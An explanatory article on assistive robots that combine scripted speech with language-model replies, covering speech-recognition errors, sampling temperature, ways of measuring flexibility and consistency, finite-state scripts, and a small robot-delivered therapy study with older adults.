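# Mixing scripted lines and language-model replies in assistive robots

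## How an assistive robot holds a conversation

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly by talking and interacting with them, not by physical work. *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) introduced this definition and placed such robots where two existing fields overlap. Assistive robotics had largely meant machines that help disabled people through contact, such as robotic wheelchairs and manipulator arms. Socially interactive robotics covered machines whose main task is interaction for its own sake. A socially assistive robot also interacts with people, but its aim is measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. One of the paper's examples is a stroke treatment in which a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened arm. The therapist never touches the patient, so a talking robot can attempt the same job, with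 less risk of injury than a machine that moves limbs.

A memory exercise is a typical use. *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)* (Vinay, Uetova and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with an animated face that reads out a shopping list of up to five items. The person says the list back in any order, and the robot repeats any items they missed.

Other robots guide people through stretches. *Technical Feasibility of Supervision of Stretching Exercises by a Humanoid Robot Coach* (Blanchard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a humanoid that demonstrates seated movements to back-pain patients while explaining them aloud. A camera records the patient's attempt, a program compares it with a version that therapists recorded, and a loudspeaker in the robot's head plays a correction such as "Your trunk was not flexed enough." Social and physical help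 can overlap, since some robot coaches involve touch. The robot in *Exercise Specialists' Evaluation of Robot-led Physical Therapy for People with Parkinson's Disease* (Lamsey, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) holds out a soft bubble as the target for each stretch.

A robot that coaches stretching can get through a session with a few dozen prewritten sentences, but a companion robot has no exercise to lead, and when it asks about a person's past it has to handle whatever they answer. Vinay and colleagues mention that NAO, a small commercial humanoid, has been used to read newspapers to older adults, ask about their past and nod while they answer. Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that some US states now subsidise companion robots for older people through public health-care programmes.

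### One spoken turn

Suppose a woman named Ruth has just heard the list "milk, bread, pears" and starts to repeat it. One or more microphones pick up her voice. GRACE has an array of four, and a ring of lights that glows green while the robot is listening and red while it is speaking or processing. Simpler robots leave the timing to the user. *Botson* (2026) presents a low-cost research robot that has the person press a button before speaking.

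The system then has to decide when Ruth has finished. Most practical systems still rely on silence or a voice-activity threshold, according to *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026). Human listeners predict the end of a turn and prepare their answer before it comes, because planning a sentence takes longer than the usual gap between speakers. The children's language-learning robot in *ELLA* (2026) waits up to ten seconds for a child to begin. It closes the turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after an extra half-second once a separate detector has judged the utterance complete. If Ruth pauses for two seconds while trying to think of the third item, a robot with a 1.5-second limit will treat "milk, bread" as her whole answer. A three-second limit would give her time but add three seconds of silence after every quick reply.

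Speech recognition turns the recorded sound into text. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses the recognition model Whisper for this step in a system that talks with people with dementia about their own photographs. A transcript leaves out how the person sounded, so the system also measures pitch and intensity, and takes a still picture of the speaker's face every two seconds.

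The text goes to the dialogue manager, the part of the program that decides what the robot does next. In GRACE, this is software on an external computer that works through an authored file of talk and listen commands. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, use a web application on the user's laptop for the equivalent job in a system that leads students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The application holds the sequence of steps, sends a tabletop robot high-level commands for speech and movement, and waits for the robot to report completion before moving on. A dialogue manager can also send the transcript to a language model to generate a reply. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the prompt follows a template and includes the photograph under discussion, earlier parts of the conversation and a profile supplied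 by family members or caregivers.

Speech synthesis converts the chosen words into sound. GRACE stores its synthesised audio for reuse, so it synthesises a fixed line only once. A newly composed reply has no stored audio, so the user has to wait for synthesis. *ELLA* shortens this wait by sending the text to the synthesiser in chunks and playing the first chunk as soon as it is ready.

The last step is gesture, which has to match the words. *ELLA*'s language model returns each short utterance with a facial expression, a gesture from a fixed bank, and rough timing. In *Botson*, the model returns text and one of five emotion labels. The text goes to the voice and the label to the microcontroller.

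Latency, the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the robot's, includes the silence the system waits through, then recognition, the decision, any call to a language model, and synthesis. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) attributes slow replies and the loss of tone of voice to this chain of steps, and replaces it with models that take in speech and produce speech directly. The chain does have the advantage that the conversation exists as text between stages, so a program can compare it with a list, store it, or swap it for a prepared line.

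### What a misheard word does

Many errors arise during speech recognition. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists the usual causes as background television or radio, several people talking at once, and the monotone or hesitant speech of some older adults. Later stages that receive only the transcript cannot check it against the audio.

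Suppose Ruth names all three items correctly, but the recogniser returns "milk, bread, stairs". A program that searches for the exact word "pears" will mark it as missing. The robot then repeats "pears", and Ruth thinks she forgot a word she had just said. This mistake is particularly bad in a memory exercise because it looks the same as forgetting, the problem the exercise is meant to address.

A language model can sometimes recover from a speech recognition error. Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures*, report a case from a guessing game in Swedish with preschool children who have language difficulties. The robot described a striped animal from foreign countries. A child answered "tigel" (in the English translation), and the recogniser returned "dig". The model still replied that the answer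 was almost correct and supplied the word "tiger". Tags in the reply gave the robot an excited face and turned its head towards the next child.

A program that accepted only the exact word would have rejected the child's answer. The language model compensated for the transcription error by using the expected answer, not the child's voice. If the child had really said "dig", the model would have received the same transcript and could have given the same encouragement. This hardly matters in a guessing game, but in Ruth's exercise the same leniency could credit her with an item she never recalled, because GRACE uses a language model to help determine which items a person has named.

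Errors can also affect later turns. *Botson* sends the conversation history to the model with each new transcript, so a word misheard in the second turn may still be part of the input in the tenth. Designers therefore provide fallbacks. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends a retry and an on-screen prompt, with human support as the last resort. Zhao and colleagues let people type or select an answer on a tablet, or use a repeat command to hear the robot's last response again, 10 to 25 per cent slower.

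### Two sources for the robot's words

Shi, Landrum and colleagues (2024) note in *How Can Large Language Models Enable Better Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction* that before language models, these robots relied mainly on predefined rules or on a hidden human operator (which researchers call "Wizard of Oz"). A rule-based robot speaks scripted utterances, which are lines that people wrote and approved before the conversation. People also write the flow, which is the order of steps and the conditions for moving from one to the next, and programmers often build it as a state machine. Blanchard and colleagues' stretching coach works this way, with corrections that physiotherapists and psychologists developed.

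The newer source is the large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply piece by piece. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines LLMs more technically as models with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) built on a network design called the Transformer. A generated reply is a line that an LLM composes during the conversation.

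Hybrid dialogue combines scripted and generated lines in one program. In GRACE's opening small talk, the robot asks set questions about siblings, hobbies and home town, and a language model responds to each answer with a supportive remark or a fun fact. The breathing exercise and the farewell follow rules. Kian and colleagues similarly keep the steps of each therapy exercise in authored modules and call GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the activities that need generated dialogue.

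An invented exchange with Ruth shows the mixture at close range.

| Speaker | Words | Source of the robot's line |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | "Before we start, what did you like to grow in your garden?" | Scripted |
| Ruth | "Tomatoes, mostly. The slugs got the rest." | |
| Robot | "Slugs have good taste, then. Home-grown tomatoes are hard to beat." | Generated |
| Robot | "Here is today's list: milk, bread, pears. Please say it back to me." | Scripted |
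| Ruth | "Milk, bread, and something for the slugs." | |
| Robot | "Milk and bread are right. The one still missing is pears." | Scripted |

Nobody could have written the remark about slugs in advance, because nobody knew Ruth would mention them. An author could have scripted "How lovely, thank you for telling me", but that fits almost any answer and doesn't show that the robot registered hers. The shopping list, however, should be scripted, because if a model reworded it or added an item, Ruth's result could no longer be compared with last week's.

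The last line could have been scripted or generated. The scripted version is clear and correct but doesn't acknowledge her joke. A generated reply might have acknowledged it, but might also have left out the pears.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model does not retrieve a finished sentence. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is called sampling. The conversion uses the softmax formula:

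$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing it, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how varied the model's choice of words is.

Take the moment after "Slugs have good", and pretend that only three continuations exist: "taste" with a score of 2, "timing" with 1 and "manners" with 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives these probabilities:

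| Continuation | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taste" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| "timing" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| "manners" | 0 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

Dividing by 0.2 is the same as multiplying by 5, so the lower temperature changes the scores to 10, 5 and 0 before the exponential is applied. The ranking stays the same, but the highest-scoring option is now chosen almost every time. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At 2, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

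The differences build up over a whole reply. If a reply is twenty tokens long and the candidates score 2, 1 and 0 at every step, the chance of drawing the top candidate all twenty times is about 0.87 at temperature 0.2 and about 0.0003 at temperature 1. Real scores vary from step to step, and each token drawn changes the scores that follow, so one unlikely word early on can change the rest of the sentence.

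A low temperature does not make a generated reply as dependable as a scripted one. It makes the model's most probable wording come up more reliably for a given input, but no person has read that wording beforehand, and it may be wrong or unkind. The input also rarely repeats. Ruth will phrase her answer differently tomorrow, or the recogniser will return "stairs" for "pears", and the change in text will change the model's scores.

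An author who scripts a line knows exactly what Ruth will hear, but has to choose the words before Ruth has said anything. The robot's designers therefore have to work out, line by line, which words people should write in advance and what is lost by doing so.

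## What flexibility and consistency mean for a robot's speech

Designers often describe the choice between scripted and generated lines as a choice between consistency and flexibility. Each term covers several properties that researchers can measure separately, and a robot can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it may word every reply differently but ignore what a user tells it, or complete every step of an exercise but contradict what it said the day before.

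| Property | Part of | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of unexpected input | Flexibility | Share of unforeseen remarks that get a relevant reply |
| Fit to the individual | Flexibility | How much closer the robot's lines are to this person's profile than to other people's |
| Recovery from misunderstanding | Flexibility | Share of misunderstandings cleared up within two turns |
| Variety of wording | Flexibility | Share of the robot's sentences that are new to this person |
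| Same content for the same input | Consistency | Share of inputs on which ten repeated runs all agree |
| Fidelity to the care or therapy protocol | Consistency | Share of required steps delivered |
| No contradiction of earlier turns | Consistency | Contradictions per session, including contradictions of earlier sessions |
| Stable character | Consistency | Share of transcript pairs from different days that raters attribute to the same character |
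| Predictability for the user | Consistency | How closely the user's forecasts match what the robot does |

### Measuring flexibility

Coverage is easiest to see in a robot that takes fixed commands. *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction* (Birr, Bärmann and colleagues) describes a humanoid whose grammar accepts "bring", "give" or "fetch", followed by "me the", an object and optionally a location. The grammar's coverage is the share of requests that match one of its patterns. "Could you get my glasses?" does not match this pattern, and when no pattern fits, the program passes the request to a language model. A model's coverage has to include only replies that address what the person said, because a model replies to almost anything and counting every reply would put its coverage near 100 per cent.

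*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how well a voice assistant's replies fit each user. The 80 participants, aged 65 to 80, talked with the assistant on a tablet rather than a robot. Its model received a profile of each person's health and goals and, in many sessions, a summary of earlier ones. The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to score how similar the assistant's turns were to these texts. The turns were much closer to the person's profile for the session's topic than to the same person's profiles for other topics, by 1.81 standard deviations. They were only 0.08 standard deviations closer to that person's profile than to other participants' profiles on the same topic. Participants still rated the tailoring at 3.79 to 3.97 out of 5. The ratings alone would have suggested more individual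 fit than the transcripts show, although the similarity score misses adjustments of pace or style that participants may have noticed.

To measure recovery, a rater finds each misunderstanding in a transcript and counts the turns until the robot acts on what the person meant. Recovery depends partly on where the program sends the person's replies. When the model in Birr and colleagues' system asks a clarifying question, the program sends the answer straight back to the model. Otherwise, the grammar might treat the answer as a new command.

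Variety is easy to count, but generating replies with a language model does not guarantee it. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots*, Fu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a robot whose model works directly with speech, and participants described its feedback as generic and repetitive. A script with twenty versions of "well done" could be more varied.

### Measuring consistency

A model's consistency across runs depends on whether the researcher compares its wording or its answers. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times with the temperature at 0. They counted how often all ten texts were identical and how often all ten answers were. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 95.2 per cent of the questions, but it did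 not produce ten identical texts for any question. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, but the two counts are still a useful way to separate wording from content.

"The same input" also needs a definition. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports identical outputs across runs once the current date was held constant in the hidden instructions that accompany each request. For a robot, the input includes those instructions, the user's profile and the conversation so far. Two people with different profiles can both say "I'm tired" and get different replies without the robot being inconsistent.

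To measure protocol fidelity, Viranda and colleagues listed the components that each type of session required and checked 449 transcripts for them, using a language model whose labels they compared with human ones. The assistant delivered over 90 per cent of the required evidence-based components in its two health check-ins, 59 per cent in sessions on social wellness and 54 per cent in sessions on physical wellness. Omissions occurred even in conversations that read coherently, so a listener would hardly notice that, for example, an action plan was missing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes the same problem in exposure therapy for trauma. Synthetic sessions had turn-taking much like that of real ones, but differed in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress.

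A count of a robot's contradictions must include contradictions with what it said in earlier sessions. Robots often carry information between sessions as summaries, and according to *MistyPilot* (2026), which describes control software for a small social robot, language models accumulate errors when they summarise a dialogue repeatedly. The software therefore includes a separate module that manages the state of the task. Without such a record, a robot can treat a mistake in one session's summary as fact in the next.

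Stable character is harder to score. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 27 specialists in human-robot interaction, who worked in three groups. The specialists doubted that users reliably read a robot's personality from its behaviour, and one group wrote that "subtle cues are often missed". This is a reason to have raters compare transcripts side by side instead of asking users whether the robot seemed like itself. The groups treated identity over time mainly as a problem of memory. Ashok and colleagues also reviewed the prompts from ten earlier robot studies. Nine defined who the robot was, but none described what its body and sensors could do. A robot with such a prompt could keep a consistent manner and still claim to see a garden when it has no camera.

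Predictability for the user concerns forecasts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score how well an AI system's stated confidence matches its success. The same formula works for a person's confidence in a robot:

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Before each of $n$ turns, the user states a probability $c_i$ that the robot will handle the request, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the user is 90 per cent sure and the robot succeeds, the squared error $(c_i - y_i)^2$ is 0.01. If it fails, the error is 0.81. A robot that always fails at one kind of request can still have low errors, because the user soon learns not to make that request.

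### Cases that pull the measures apart

Suppose the robot tells Ruth, "Milk and bread are right. The one still missing is pears." On another run, with the same input, it says, "You have the milk and the bread, so only the pears are left." These replies would fail a test for identical wording but pass one that checks which items are credited and which are missing. A third reply, "Nearly there, have another think", has a similar tone but doesn't tell Ruth what she forgot. The researcher has to decide before the test which facts a reply must include.

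A script can also be reliably wrong for one person. Suppose Harold uses a wheelchair, and his exercise session always opens with "Please stand up." The robot delivers the step exactly as the protocol prescribes, every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome on a task as

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The script never works for Harold, so $p$ is 0 and $C$ is 1, a perfect score. A generated opening that takes account of the wheelchair nine times out of ten has a $p$ of 0.9 and a $C$ of only 0.64, yet it serves him far better. As Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, put it, "A system can repeat the same wrong answer." The reverse also occurs. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports models with almost identical accuracy that differed widely in how consistently they answered a given question.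 A consistency score therefore needs a score for correctness or fit beside it.

A robot can also follow its protocol fully and still contradict itself. For example, a protocol might require the robot to agree one small exercise goal with Ruth in every session. On Monday they settle on an evening walk. On Tuesday the robot has no record of this, warns her that evening exercise disturbs sleep, and agrees on morning stretches. Both sessions score 100 per cent for fidelity, but Ruth has received contradictory advice. If her physiotherapist had changed the plan overnight, the robot would have been right to contradict itself, provided it told her about the change. A count of contradictions should therefore leave out corrections that the robot announces.

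### The continuum of Leusmann and colleagues

Leusmann, Wang and Mayer (2024), in *Comparing Rule-based and LLM-based Methods to Enable Active Robot Assistant Conversations*, place rule-based and LLM-based assistants at the "outer points of a continuum". At one end, a state machine runs the dialogue. They credit it with transparency, predictable and internally consistent responses, and control for users and developers. However, it responds poorly to requests outside its rules, usually has one fixed personality, and becomes unmanageable as the rules multiply. At the other end, a language model responds to nearly any request and adapts to users' preferences, but its decisions are hard to explain, its output is sometimes unexpected, it needs a lot of data, and it can reproduce bias from its training.

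Leusmann and colleagues based all of this on argument and earlier literature, and took no measurements of their own. They proposed a user study to compare the two kinds of assistant on trust, users' sense of control, usability and fluency, and wrote that the effect on trust and control was unclear. A fixed rule gives the same response to the same recognised input almost by definition, so that claim needs little evidence. The claim that novices might prefer predictability needs more, because it is a guess about people. The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite, since a language model copes better with incomplete requests.

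Two of the paper's terms, "unpredictable" and "hybrid", need care. The paper calls language models unpredictable because their decisions are hard to understand, but a program can be impossible to explain and still give the same output every time. The hybrid it places between the two ends is a fine-tuned model, which developers have trained further for a purpose but which still composes every line. Systems that combine generation with rule-based execution, common in the research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, are a different kind of hybrid because only some of their behaviour is fixed. Later work has begun to supply measurements, such as the lab comparison in *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), where the model-based robot adapted better than the scripted one but engaged people only marginally more.

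### Strong models still answer inconsistently

Models have improved greatly since Leusmann and colleagues wrote in 2024. If the inconsistency had disappeared, the case for scripts would be much weaker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have changes such as new names or reordered clauses. Each model answered every question six times.

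The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, which meant answering all four versions correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

Some of this drop follows from simple probability. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets sixteen answers in a row right with probability $0.97^{16}$, or about 61 per cent. The real figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The consistent errors resemble Harold's script, and asking again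 will not remove them. Taking the most common of several answers could reduce the occasional errors, but the user would wait longer for a reply.

Small changes in a question also mattered. Among the twelve best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures in only one of the four versions. Ruth rarely phrases an answer the same way twice, so a robot faces this kind of variation each time she answers. Answering faster may make failures more common. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent on the sixteen-answer standard when it used less computation before each answer, although a few models barely changed. A robot that has to reply within a second or two may need the faster setting.

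The percentages do not carry over directly to conversation. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already tripped up some model, and 58 per cent of them include an image. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers. On the question families without images, the nine best models met the sixteen-answer standard 83 to 97 per cent of the time. Each question also stood alone, so the test did not cover protocols or contradictions of earlier turns. It does show that even the strongest models are inconsistent on tasks they can clearly do. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap among 15 models that carry out multi-step tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little.

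### The trade-off claim, premise by premise

The usual argument for a trade-off runs as follows.

1. A scripted line comes out the same every time.
2. An author cannot foresee everything a person will say.
3. A language model can respond to remarks that nobody foresaw.
4. A language model's replies vary between runs and with small changes in the input.
5. Therefore a robot can gain flexibility only by giving up consistency.

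Premise 1 is true of the words in a line, but the robot may still pick the wrong line because that choice depends on speech recognition. Premise 2 is plainly true. Premise 3 is true of coverage, but the results of Viranda and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues show that coverage does not guarantee close fit or varied wording.

Premise 4 joins two claims, and the first, that replies vary between runs, is largely a matter of engineering. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. They first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware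 adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ slightly, which occasionally gives a different token the highest score. After the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a similar method. That method also lets a developer fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that even a model at a higher temperature repeats itself exactly. The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* support the second claim, that a slightly different input can produce a different answer, and neither method prevents this.

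The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true, because the premises describe two extreme designs and the conclusion covers every design in between. It claims that if one design is more flexible than another, it is also less consistent. A single robot that is better than another on both counts disproves this, and a badly written script is easy to beat on both. The claim is true by definition if it is limited to designs where neither property can be improved without reducing the other, but then it gives a designer no guidance. A list of which properties conflict, and why, would be more useful.

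### Which properties conflict

| Flexibility | Consistency | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | Identical wording every time | Logical |
| A reply to the details of an unforeseen remark | A user who can forecast the exact words | Logical |
| Wording fitted to the individual | A protocol that fixes the exact words | Logical |
| Coverage | A protocol that fixes the steps but not the words | Engineering |
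| Coverage | Same content across repeats and rephrasings | Engineering |
| Coverage | No contradiction of earlier turns | Engineering |
| Fit to the individual | Stable character | None |
| Variety of wording | Same content | None |
| Recovery from misunderstanding | Fidelity to the protocol | None |
| Fit to the individual | No contradiction of earlier turns | None |

Flexibility and consistency logically conflict only over exact wording. A robot cannot vary a sentence and also keep it identical, however much models improve. The conflict matters for Ruth's shopping list but hardly at all for a remark about her tomatoes.

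Flexibility and consistency are compatible goals that conflict in practice because current systems struggle to achieve both at once. Clinical researchers call the combination "flexibility within fidelity", meaning that the therapist adapts the delivery but keeps the core steps. Viranda and colleagues found no significant link between how closely a session drew on the person's own profile and how many required components it delivered. This is weak evidence that personalisation and consistency are compatible, because the assistant made so little use of individual profiles that personalisation had little chance to interfere. Models are also known to follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. The text chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) therefore gives the model that writes the reply only the instructions for the current phase, and uses a separate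 call to judge the user's progress.

Stored structure can reduce variation in content. Bagal and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, and treated differently worded names for a theme as the same. On a scale where 0 means that two runs share all their themes and 1 means that they share none, the average difference was 0.77. It fell to 0.10 when the model worked from a stored set of categories, though such a set could miss a new complaint that fits none of them. Birr and colleagues use a shared record to prevent a different failure, in which the model cannot interpret a command because it did not handle the previous one. When a user says "Move one step forward" and then "a little further", the grammar handles the first command and the model the second, so the program writes every command into a memory that the model can read. They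 report no measurements of how well this works.

Where the table shows no conflict, one property often helps the other. A robot that notices it has misheard Ruth can return to the step she missed, which raises its fidelity score. A cheerful character can stay cheerful while talking to one person about slugs and to another about football. A good record of earlier sessions helps the robot both fit its replies to the person and avoid contradictions. If the record shows that Ruth chose an evening walk on Monday, the robot can ask on Tuesday how the walk went, and it has the information to avoid advising her against the walk.

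## Scripted speech and its limits

The flow of a scripted conversation is often a finite-state machine, which means that at any moment the program is in one of a fixed number of states, such as "asking about breakfast" or "saying goodbye". Each state has an authored line, or a few to pick from, and a set of transitions. A transition pairs a condition with the state that follows when the condition holds. In symbols,

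$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $x_t$ is what the program has just recognised (a word, a silence, a time on the clock) and $\delta$ is the author's table of transitions. Nothing else enters the formula, so two people who reach the same state by different routes get the same treatment from then on.

A medication reminder needs only six states. The timing below comes from MedBuddy, a program for Amazon's Echo voice assistant, but the wording is invented. *Medication Adherence Reminder System for Virtual Home Assistants* (Corbett, Combs and colleagues, 2021) reports a 60-day test of MedBuddy.

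| State | Robot's line | Conditions and next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | None | 7.45 p.m.: First alert |
| First alert | "Ruth, your tablet is due at eight." | "I took it": Taken. 15 minutes without a report: Second alert |
| Second alert | "It's eight o'clock, time for your tablet." | "I took it": Taken. 15 minutes without a report: Third alert |
| Third alert | "This is the last reminder for tonight's tablet." | "I took it": Taken. 15 minutes without a report: No report |
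| Taken | "Thank you. I've noted that." | Midnight: Waiting |
| No report | None (the program messages Ruth's daughter) | Midnight: Waiting |

If Ruth says "I took it" at ten to eight, the machine moves to Taken and the other two alerts never play. If she asks "Is that the white one?", no condition matches, so the machine stays in its current state. At eight o'clock it reminds her to take the tablet, even though she still doesn't know which one it is.

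Even a machine this small can contain mistakes. Corbett and colleagues gave MedBuddy to 25 students who took oral contraceptives. When a student took a pill late in the evening, the program sometimes logged it under the following day and cancelled that day's alerts. An author could introduce the same fault into Ruth's reminder by adding a transition from Waiting to Taken so that she can report a tablet early. A report at five past midnight would then cancel the next evening's alerts.

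### Three answers at six turns

The reminder stays small because it needs only one fact from Ruth, but a chat about her week needs more. Suppose the author expects three possible answers at each of six turns and writes a separate reply for every history of answers. The number of histories triples with each turn, from 3 after the first to $3^6 = 729$ after the sixth, so the author has to write 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 replies for a conversation that lasts a few minutes.

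The usual remedy is to merge the branches. The robot gives one of three replies, and all three lead to the same next question, which brings the total down to 3 × 6 = 18. But the robot's later lines then no longer depend on Ruth's earlier answers. If she says at the first turn that her knee is bad, the robot may still suggest a brisk walk at the fifth.

In an intermediate design, the machine stores only the first answer. The first turn then needs 3 replies, and each of the other five needs 9, one for each pairing of the stored answer with the new one.

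| What the script remembers | Replies to write |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The first answer | 48 |
| The first two answers | 120 |
| Every answer | 1,092 |

These totals assume that every later reply depends on what the machine has stored. In practice, an author would write extra versions only of the replies where the knee matters. An author can also store a word in a variable and insert it into a later line, as in "How was the [activity]?", without adding states, but the rest of the sentence has to fit whatever word is stored.

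*Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024), which describes a virtual receptionist, covers the same remedies. Merging branches makes the graph more compact, and reusable modules simplify it further, but the result is still "complex and huge". A single loop that picks from a pool of actions, each with its own conditions, shrinks the graph drastically, but one badly specified condition can trigger two actions at once. Writing dialogue by hand also takes a lot of labour. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a chatbot built for an Amazon competition, whose first version had only 17 topics because its five developers wrote both the content and the decision logic by hand. The next year, four people produced 27 topics in less time, using a graphical editor and a trained network that took over much of the logic.

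Galvão Gomes da Silva, Kavanagh and colleagues (2018) used a script without branches in *Experiences of a Motivational Interview Delivered by a Robot*. Their NAO robot asked a fixed series of questions about becoming more active. The team had role-played possible answers until each question made sense whatever the person had just said. The robot warned people at the start that it might ask something they had already answered. Some of the 20 participants still found being asked again frustrating, though one said it made him think further.

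All of these counts cover only the answers that the author expects. A fourth answer lies outside all 729 paths.

### What a script secures

People can check a script before a robot speaks it. Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues (2022), in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises*, wrote 150 lines for Pepper, a humanoid robot that asked people to recall impactful events, accomplishments and things they were grateful for. A psychologist helped them cut phrases that seemed patronising or dismissive, then spent an hour with the robot and noted further changes. One participant still felt condescended to when the robot said "well done".

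The order of steps is just as easy to inspect. In *Serious Games to Support Cognitive Exercise in Older Adults*, da Silva, Cecim and colleagues draw memory games for the EVA robot as flowcharts before writing them in the robot's scripting language, so a therapist can trace every route through a game and check that it gives feedback on the answer.

Designers can also control how scripted lines sound. Much of the programming for the motivational interview went into the speed and intonation of each sentence, which is possible only when the sentence is written in advance.

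A script gives every participant in a trial the same questions, and another team can reuse it. Axelsson and colleagues compared a fixed-script control with two versions that adapted to people's facial expressions. If the control robot had improvised, they could not have told whether a difference in ratings came from the adaptation or from the words.

The motivational interview also roughly shows which parts of a therapy can be scripted. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style in which the client, not the counsellor, voices the reasons for change. Two of the researchers rated their own script from 0 to 3 on the components of the method. It scored 3 for open questions, drawing out the person's own reasons, building confidence and strengthening commitment, but 0 for expressing empathy, responding to resistance and adapting to how ready the person was to change. A counsellor can prepare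 the components that scored 3 in advance, but those that scored 0 depend on what the client says.

### Ryan: seven hours of therapy from 165 patterns

Before generated replies were common in assistive robots, two studies used scripts for much more than reminders. A few years earlier, *A Systematic Literature Review of Experiments in Socially Assistive Robotics* (2017) had found partly scripted behaviour in every study of humanoid robots it covered.

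The first robot, Ryan, has an animated face projected from behind onto a mask. Dino, Zandie and colleagues (2019), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Using A Conversational Social Robot*, used it to treat depression in older adults. They wrote the dialogue in AIML, a markup language made up of categories, each of which pairs a response with a pattern to match against the user's words. Another tag ties a category to the robot's previous question, so that the robot can respond differently to "yes" after "Did you go out today?" and "yes" after "Do you feel low?" The linked categories form a finite-state machine in which branches can merge again. The program also stored details such as the person's name and birthplace for later sessions.

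The script had 165 categories, with 10 pictures, 13 videos and 4 pieces of music. It followed a published therapy manual through an introduction and two sessions each on how thoughts, activities and other people affect mood. Four residents of a senior living facility met Ryan for seven sessions of about an hour, over four weeks. Before and after the sessions, they completed two depression questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS). Higher scores on both mean more symptoms.

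| Participant | PHQ-9 before | PHQ-9 after | GDS before | GDS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 80 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Man, 93 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Woman, 62 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Woman, 69 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Only the first participant improved on both scales. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 12.5 to 9.5 and the average GDS score from 12.5 to 11.5. The study had four participants and no control group, so these changes could reflect the passage of time, the attention participants received or, as Dino and colleagues suggest, the excitement of taking part. They call the robot a viable alternative to therapy from a human, but they did not compare the two.

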